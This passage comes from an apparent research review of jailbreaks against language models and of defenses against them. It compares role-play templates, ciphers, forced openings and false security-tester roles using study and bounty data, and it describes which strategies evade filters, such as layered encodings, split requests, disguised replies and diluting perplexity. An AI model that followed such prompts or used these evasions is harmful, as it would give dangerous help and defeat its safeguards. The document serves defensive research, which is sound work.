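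Grouping prompts by wording would tend to miss ciphers, though. "How do I boil an egg?" and "What time is it in Paris?" share little text in ROT13, so two uses of the same cipher could easily end up in different groups. Users may also share an encoding as a tip, such as "try asking in Morse code", rather than as a full prompt that a researcher's software would extract.

Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character. Shen and colleagues point out that this similarity makes them hard to detect by meaning alone. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as many as ordinary prompts.

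Most people who posted jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of 803 accounts, 632 shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days. Users of one group of prompts asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection, and those prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Public collections therefore miss some prompts and pick up others late.

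The researchers tested five prompts from each of the 11 large groups on 390 forbidden questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 41.0 percent of the time without a jailbreak, 68.5 percent on average with one, and 99.8 percent with the best prompt. The average prompt therefore raised the rate by 27.5 percentage points.

Some prompts made the model less helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a series of political campaign emails when asked plainly, but refused under one role-play prompt because the task did not suit the character. The prompts also soon became less effective. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

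### A classroom exercise

People mostly post prompts they think worked, but an exercise that records every attempt can also show what people try without success. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva, an Italian model with 7 billion parameters. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Researchers then labeled the techniques in each conversation and often found more than one.

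| Family | Conversations | Share of all conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals, including refusal suppression and forced openings | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Misleading examples, false facts or gradual escalation | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
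| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Automatically discovered triggers | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Students used impersonation and fiction five times as often as encoding, and their success rate was 5.7 percentage points higher with them. The margin of error is about 5.5 points if we treat the conversations as independent, but the true uncertainty is larger because many conversations count toward several technique families and each student contributed many conversations. Encoding did not clearly succeed more often than using no technique.

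Minerva's size may explain the weak result for encoding, since other open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could not read base64. The encoding family also includes misspelling, synonyms and rare languages, so its score does not measure ciphers alone. Some of the tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word, had nothing to do with harmful requests.

Forced openings succeeded much more often than the rest of their family. The researchers count them under prefix injection, which succeeded in 31.1 percent of the conversations that combined it with other techniques (19 of about 61). DAN succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations.

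### Attacks on filtered models

When a company puts filters around its model, experienced attackers have to get past the filters as well as the model. A role-play prompt may get the model to answer, but the answer is still in plain language that a filter can recognize. An encoded answer may get past both the model and the filter.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty program in which Anthropic offered people up to $15,000 each to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype filter. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, ideally with one universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part. They tried role play, DAN-style templates, encodings, text inside images, gradual escalation and splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces.

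None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. The highest-scoring reports mainly used two strategies, rewording the question until it looked harmless and getting the model to write very long answers, rather than classic role play or ciphers. Long answers scored well because the automatic grader gave credit for each relevant detail. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which here was the grading.

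Anthropic then opened a public challenge for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and four answered all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company lists four kinds of strategy that worked best:

- ciphers and encodings that got past the filter on the model's output
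- role play, often placed in the system prompt
- harmless words in place of harmful keywords
- prompt injection, in which text in the message poses as instructions with higher authority

Anthropic does not say how many successes each kind produced, so the list doesn't show whether ciphers worked better than role play. The role-play result also may not apply to a chat window, where users can't write the system prompt.

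Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that later tests of the same kind of filter found two remaining weaknesses. Attackers could break a request into scattered pieces for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its answer. The first method transforms the request and the second transforms the reply, so both are functions in this report's terms. Both exploited a filter that judged inputs and outputs separately.

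Of the 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, 15 came from bug bounties, five from expert red-teaming organizations (government AI safety institutes in the UK and US) and eight from published sources.

| Source | Jailbreaks | With ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | 15 | 11 |
| Red-teaming organizations | 5 | 3 |
| Published | 8 | 5 |

Ciphers make up 14 of the 20 jailbreaks from bounties and red teams and five of the eight published ones, which are similar shares given such small numbers. The total of 19 ciphers out of 28 shows that experts considered ciphers worth developing, but not how often they use them, because the researchers selected the set to cover a broad range of techniques. Most of the 28 no longer defeat Anthropic's current filters.

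### Why these records don't give success rates

The number of jailbreaks of one kind in a collection depends on three things:

entries = attempts × success rate × share of successes that people submit

A success rate describes only the second. Here are two invented collections, a public website and a bounty program for a filtered model.

| Collection | Kind | Attempts | Success rate | Share submitted | Entries |
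|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Role play | 10,000 | 20% | 10% | 200 |
| Website | Cipher | 500 | 40% | 2% | 4 |
| Bounty | Role play | 5,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 5 |
| Bounty | Cipher | 2,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 10 |

On the website, 98 percent of the entries are role play, although ciphers work twice as often. In the bounty program, two thirds are ciphers, although 99.5 percent of cipher attempts fail. The last column alone does not show any of this.

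On real websites, role play makes up a larger share of the jailbreaks people submit than encodings do. A user can paste a template around any request, while a cipher usually requires a tool to encode the request and decode the reply. People also write variants of popular templates, which raise the count without adding a new idea.

A bounty program has the opposite bias, because participants have little reason to submit a prompt that the filter stops, even if it works well on an unfiltered model. Changing the filter, the questions or the grader can also change which kinds of attack succeed. That may be why rewording and long answers led in the first Anthropic program, while ciphers and role play were prominent in the second.

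Participants in the public challenge held more than 300,000 chats, or almost 900 each on average. Four of the 339 participants won, which is a success rate per person over many attempts, not per prompt.

Attackers also change the request itself, which makes failures hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the bounty prompts on a model with no safety training to make it refuse, and only about 16 percent got an answer detailed enough to count. They suspect that participants had changed the questions so much to avoid the filter that the prompts no longer asked for the same information.

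### A false professional role

The best-documented case of misuse involved a template very different from DAN. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organizations. The attackers presented the work as defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and divided it into small tasks that seemed harmless out of context.

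The false role resembles the respectable scenarios that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, which included a red-team exercise. Giarrusso and colleagues found that 36 of the 48 students attacking Minerva used a similar technique, presenting a request as part of research, an experiment or another innocent activity. More students used this technique than any other, and it was the only one that succeeded at least once on each of the nine tasks.

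Such a role is hard to block because real security testers send similar messages. The case doesn't show how often the tactic works, since a company can report only the misuse it detects. It also doesn't separate the effect of the role from the effect of dividing up the work.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives jailbreak results by risk area (biology, violence and cybersecurity) but not by attack style. Other models wrote the attacks, so the results don't compare hand-crafted templates with encodings.

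The comparison with older models also has a selection effect, because OpenAI built the fixed set from prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that those models were therefore bound to score lower. To check whether GPT-6 Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had not contributed to training. A second test let attackers adapt over several turns and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in its products.

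The closest published score for a single style comes from a separate test in which users tried to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 percent of the time. Many templates also try to override these instructions, but the test measures whether the model follows them over the user's, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Severity here describes how much harm a jailbreak could do, not how the attacker built it. People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker's claim to have broken an earlier model, Fable 5, with a prompt shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

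## How safety training and filters affect each kind

Researchers can also use defenses to test why jailbreaks work. If a defense stops encoded requests but not role play, encoded requests probably depend on something that the defense changed. The test should also include harmless encoded requests, to check whether the defense refuses all unusual text.

### Teaching a model to refuse known styles

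The simplest defense is to collect jailbreaks that people have posted, insert harmful requests into them and train the model to refuse the results. Such training may explain why Claude v1.3 answered nothing under AIM in 2023. A model trained this way can learn that a harmful request is still harmful inside a story, which would help it refuse such requests from new characters too. It can also learn to refuse anything that looks like AIM, which would block harmless questions without protecting against other characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have learned this at least partly, since its November 2023 version also refused most harmless questions under AIM.

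Developers can encourage a model to judge the request rather than the role-play template by adding harmless questions in the same template to the training data, with helpful answers as the preferred replies. The template then no longer predicts whether the model should refuse, so the model has to decide based on the request.

Standard encodings seem easier to cover because there are fewer of them, but users can apply several in sequence. Twenty transformations give 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples, though a model may be unable to read many of these. Users can also combine different kinds of jailbreak. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining known techniques raised the number of harm categories in which attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded from one to five, out of seven.

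*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* argues that refusal training leads models to rely on superficial shortcuts even though they already have enough knowledge to refuse unfamiliar jailbreaks. Its evidence is that safety improved significantly when more replies were sampled for each prompt and the best one was kept. This shows that the model can produce a safe reply, but not that it reliably recognizes the harm. A model that refused at random 20 percent of the time would still refuse at least once in ten tries 89 percent of the time.

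### Reasoning before answering

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and had the model write reasoning and answers that referred to them. Before fine-tuning on these examples, it removed the rules from the prompts, so the model had to learn the rules themselves. It then applied reinforcement learning, using a scoring model with access to the rules.

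Reasoning before answering should help against input encodings because the model can decode a request before deciding whether to answer it. In OpenAI's published example, a user asks in ROT13 for a payment method that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, compares it with the policy and refuses. Decoding turns the request back into plain English, which safety training covers well. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 decoded a base64 request in its reply and then refused it.

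The example does not show whether safety learned from plain requests extends to encoded ones, because the training data may have included encoded requests. A direct test would compare a model trained without encoded requests to one trained on all the data. OpenAI reports "strong generalization" to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but its announcement gives no figure for encodings. It also reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests, so o1 was not just refusing more often.

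*Trading Inference Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they had more computing time to reason, without any training on those attacks. More reasoning time does not add refusal examples, so this is indirect evidence that some of the earlier failures probably came from models not applying what they had already learned.

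Deliberative alignment does not guarantee this result. Shida and colleagues report that OpenAI also used the method for gpt-oss-20b, which was vulnerable to layered ciphers in tests by Handa and colleagues.

Reasoning should also weaken forced openings, since the model reasons about the request before it starts its reply. It may help less against a false professional role, because a model can reason at length about whether a user is really a security tester and still lack the information to decide.

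### Training several ways to refuse

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened the refusal direction in models' activations, by up to 83 percent. The paper's training method tries to give the model other ways to refuse. It finds a refusal direction, removes it from the activations and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds another direction, removes both and trains again, for ten rounds in total. The training data pairs 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 4,700 harmless ones with helpful answers.

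The table shows attack success rates before and after this training for hand-written templates and for a cipher that reorders the words of the request.

| Model | Templates, before | Templates, after | Cipher, before | Cipher, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.1% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.1% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.0% | 0.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1% | 1.2% | 82.0% | 21.5% |
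| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10.6% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 3.0% |

Across all six attacks and five models, the average success rate fell from 28.4 to 1.6 percent. The best competing training method lowered it to 2.1 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The method does not train on particular attacks, yet it nearly stopped the templates on every model and the cipher on four of the five. This suggests that the two kinds of jailbreak depend partly on the same weakness, and that models can learn to refuse harmful requests in a cipher without training on examples of it. However, the harmless test requests were in ordinary language, so the models may have learned to refuse all scrambled text. Testing them on encoded harmless requests would show whether they did.

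A further experiment on Llama 3 8B supports the idea that the model had gained independent ways to refuse. Removing all ten directions after training raised the success of plain harmful requests from zero to only 1 percent. Coalson and Hong also trained a version in which each round removed only the latest direction, so the model could still use the earlier ones. Removing all ten from that version raised success to 97 percent.

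The training also reduced compliance with harmless requests, mainly those that sound dangerous. Compliance with those requests fell from 92.4 to 79.6 percent, while compliance with ordinary instructions barely changed, from 98.4 to 97.5 percent. The reported overall rate of 88.5 percent averages the two results after training.

### Perplexity filters

A filter can also look for unusual text without judging its meaning. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a message is. For a message of n tokens,

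perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all n tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter blocks messages above a chosen threshold. Coalson and Hong cite a 2023 proposal by Alon and Kamfonas to detect attacks this way.

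Base64 turns English words into character sequences that are rare in ordinary text, so most of its tokens have low probabilities. A fluent role-play prompt is as predictable as any other story. A perplexity filter should therefore catch many encodings but miss most hand-written templates, whatever they request.

Hybrids can hide an encoding in the average. Suppose a template of 300 tokens has a perplexity of 20 and surrounds a 30-token encoded request with a perplexity of 500. For the whole message,

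exp((300 × log 20 + 30 × log 500) / 330) ≈ 27

A filter with a threshold of 100 would let this message through. The filter could instead measure short stretches of text separately, but it would then also flag more of the harmless messages that contain a password, a web address or a line in an unfamiliar language.

### Guard models on the input and the output

A guard model on the input checks the user's message before the chat model receives it. A guard model on the output can check the reply once it is complete, or check the text as the chat model writes it and stop the reply partway.

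| Jailbreak | Guard on the input | Guard on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The request is readable, but the frame may make it look legitimate | The answer is readable |
| Function on the request only | The guard has to recognize the encoded request | The answer is readable |
| Function on the request and reply | The guard has to recognize the encoded request | The guard has to recognize the encoded answer |

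Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, measured how much an unfamiliar form affects five input guards. The guards blocked 97.4 percent of harmful requests in plain text, but only 43.4 percent of the same requests written as program code. Llama Guard 3 was the only one whose block rate did not fall. It blocked 94 percent in both forms, but it also flagged 61 percent of harmless requests written as code, compared with 10 percent in plain text, so at least part of its steady block rate came from reacting to the code itself.

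### Decoding before screening

One remedy is to decode a message before the guard screens it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, using 11 attacks. Five encoded the request as text, for example in base64 or program code, and six put it in an image. The model under attack first transcribed any image and restated the request in plain language, and the guard then screened the restatement. Another version of the defense also screened the undecoded text and blocked the message if the guard flagged either text.

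The table gives results for two guards protecting Qwen2.5-VL 7B. A harmful request counts as answered if at least one of the 11 attacks succeeded. The harmless requests come from a benchmark designed to measure false refusals, so the false refusal rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

| Defense | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89% | 25.8% |
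| WildGuard | 77% | 48.2% |
| WildGuard with decoding | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard with decoding and second screening | 43% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 with decoding | 78% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 with decoding and second screening | 49% | 35.5% |

Decoding made Llama Guard 3 less effective overall. In the code attack, it blocked 94 percent of harmful requests before decoding but only 21 percent afterwards, because the short restatement left out whatever had triggered the filter. Screening both the original and decoded versions recovered much of this loss.

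Decoding gave the clearest improvement where the guard could not read the original request at all. Text-only guards blocked none of the harmful requests in images, but blocked between 67 and 90 percent after transcription. This supports the view that such attacks work because the guard lacks access to the content, not because it misclassifies it.

Even with decoding and the best guard for each of the two models tested, at least one attack still worked on 68 to 70 percent of requests. With second screening, the rate across all guards and both models was lower, at 43 to 69 percent, but with three of the five guards the system then refused 83 to 91 percent of harmless requests. None of the 30 combinations of guard, model and defense kept attack success at or below 40 percent while refusing fewer than 70 percent of harmless requests.

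These results count a request as answered if any of the 11 attacks works. The average success rate across attacks was about a quarter as high. Counting any success is appropriate for an attacker who can try all 11. But Zhang and colleagues did not test role play or screen the models' replies, so the results do not show how well a complete set of filters would perform.

### Constitutional Classifiers

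Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models fine-tuned to screen both inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them using a written list of permitted and restricted content, which it calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring or purifying dangerous chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests and replies for the categories in the constitution. They then varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them into known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. Another model generated additional attacks. The researchers also added a large collection of harmless text to teach the classifiers not to flag it.

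The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code or disguise the reply, so it can block some encoded conversations even if neither classifier can decode them.

The researchers tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and transformations they had left out of the training variations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95 percent of the attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The researchers had removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, so unreadable ciphers did not inflate the block rate. The 95 percent figure combines ciphers and templates, so it does not show which kind was more likely to get through.

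A smaller comparison used a sample of prompts from the bounty program to separate the effects of the two classifiers. Claude with ordinary safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer 14 percent of the time. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 percent.

The early version that participants attacked in the bounty program refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a practical product. For the improved version, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used more varied training examples. This version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but it covered only chemical weapons. A variant with the broader constitution from the bounty program had a false refusal rate of about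 1.74 percent.

Later filters remain effective against most known prompts. In tests by Zhu and colleagues with 25 harmful biology requests, Anthropic's latest filter nearly always blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks. Some complex ciphers passed 52 to 92 percent of the time, but they reduced the model's capability by about a third. Two other attacks got through with a much smaller loss. An automated attack passed 92 to 100 percent of the time on the three models tested and reduced capability by less than 5 percent. A prompt injection passed 84 percent of the time on two of those models and reduced capability by 10 to 14 percent.

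### Locating the failure from outside

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) designed prompts to get past different stages of a commercial chatbot's defenses and tried to infer which stage failed. They distinguished defenses that check inputs from those that check outputs, and defenses that check wording from those that assess intent. They used 81 harmful requests and gave answers one third credit for some harmful details, two thirds for most of the requested information and full credit for complete compliance.

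| Form of the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Leetspeak | 7% | 5% | 15% |
| Word splitting | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Fiction | 54% | 35% | 83% |
| Academic research | 58% | 41% | 58% |

Leetspeak and word splitting did slightly worse than the plain request on every model. In one case, Claude noted that the user was breaking the request into parts, then refused it. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju attribute these results to strong checks on the input's wording. But a filter that only matched words should miss a disguised word, so it seems more likely that the models understood the requests and refused them for their meaning.

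The results for fiction and research frames depend heavily on whether partial compliance counts as success. When only complete compliance counts, the four frames that gave the request a legitimate purpose succeeded 7 percent of the time on GPT-5, 3 percent on Claude and 33 percent on Gemini. The grader received the category of harm but not the original request, so it may have credited harmful-sounding details that did not answer the request.

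The study reports even higher scores for prompts aimed at output defenses. Those prompts also gave the request a legitimate purpose, so the scores combine two effects and can't show that output filters failed. The researchers describe their stages as a useful abstraction, not a claim about how the products are built. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which prompts work than of which part of a system failed to block them.

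### The cost to fiction, code and encoded data

A small false refusal rate can still affect many people when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts. A filter that blocks 95 percent of attempts and wrongly refuses 0.38 percent of the rest blocks 95 attempts and about 3,800 legitimate conversations, so only about 2.4 percent of the conversations it blocks are attacks.

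Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for general traffic. A student asking about chemistry could therefore be wrongly refused much more often than the average suggests.

Whether a defense blocks harmless fiction depends largely on whether it reacts to the style or to the dangerous content. Role-play jailbreaks closely resemble ordinary requests to play a character, so a filter trained to recognize the style would block many harmless stories. A filter limited to weapons instructions could allow most villain characters and still block a working recipe in their dialogue. Fiction about a chemist or a terrorist would remain difficult, because writers use some realistic detail. A general false refusal rate does not show how often such stories are blocked.

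Perplexity filters can also flag harmless prompts from programmers, who often paste in base64 data, compressed code or strings of random characters, all of which can have high perplexity. Decoding base64 before screening would help if the data is text, but not if it is an image or a key. Llama Guard 3's high rate of false alarms on harmless code shows that a guard model can flag a prompt because of its format even when the content is harmless. A ban on coded conversations would also affect people who write puzzles or study classical ciphers.

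### Must a filter read everything the model can read?

Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the models they protect. If that is right, each improvement in a model's decoding ability can create a new gap in its filter.

This argument is strongest for a filter that classifies messages by their meaning and allows anything it can't decode. A filter could instead block whatever it can't decode, which would stop encoded jailbreaks but also legitimate encoded data. Anthropic's input classifier more narrowly blocks attempts to agree on a code or disguise the reply.

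The protected model can also decode messages for the filter. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, it more than doubled the number of calls to the model and sometimes lost important information. Zhu and colleagues tested a filter that receives the whole exchange, so it can use the user's instructions to interpret the reply.

A filter does not have to be as large as the model to match its reading ability. Sharma and colleagues protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which increased the computation required by 23.7 percent. But in a separate comparison, larger classifiers were consistently more robust, so a smaller filter may miss more attacks.

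A filter that fully understands a template may still be unable to determine whether a user who claims to be a security tester has permission to test the system. An output filter can avoid part of this problem by checking whether the answer would be dangerous no matter who receives it. That works better for weapons instructions than for computer security, where a real tester and an attacker may need the same answer.
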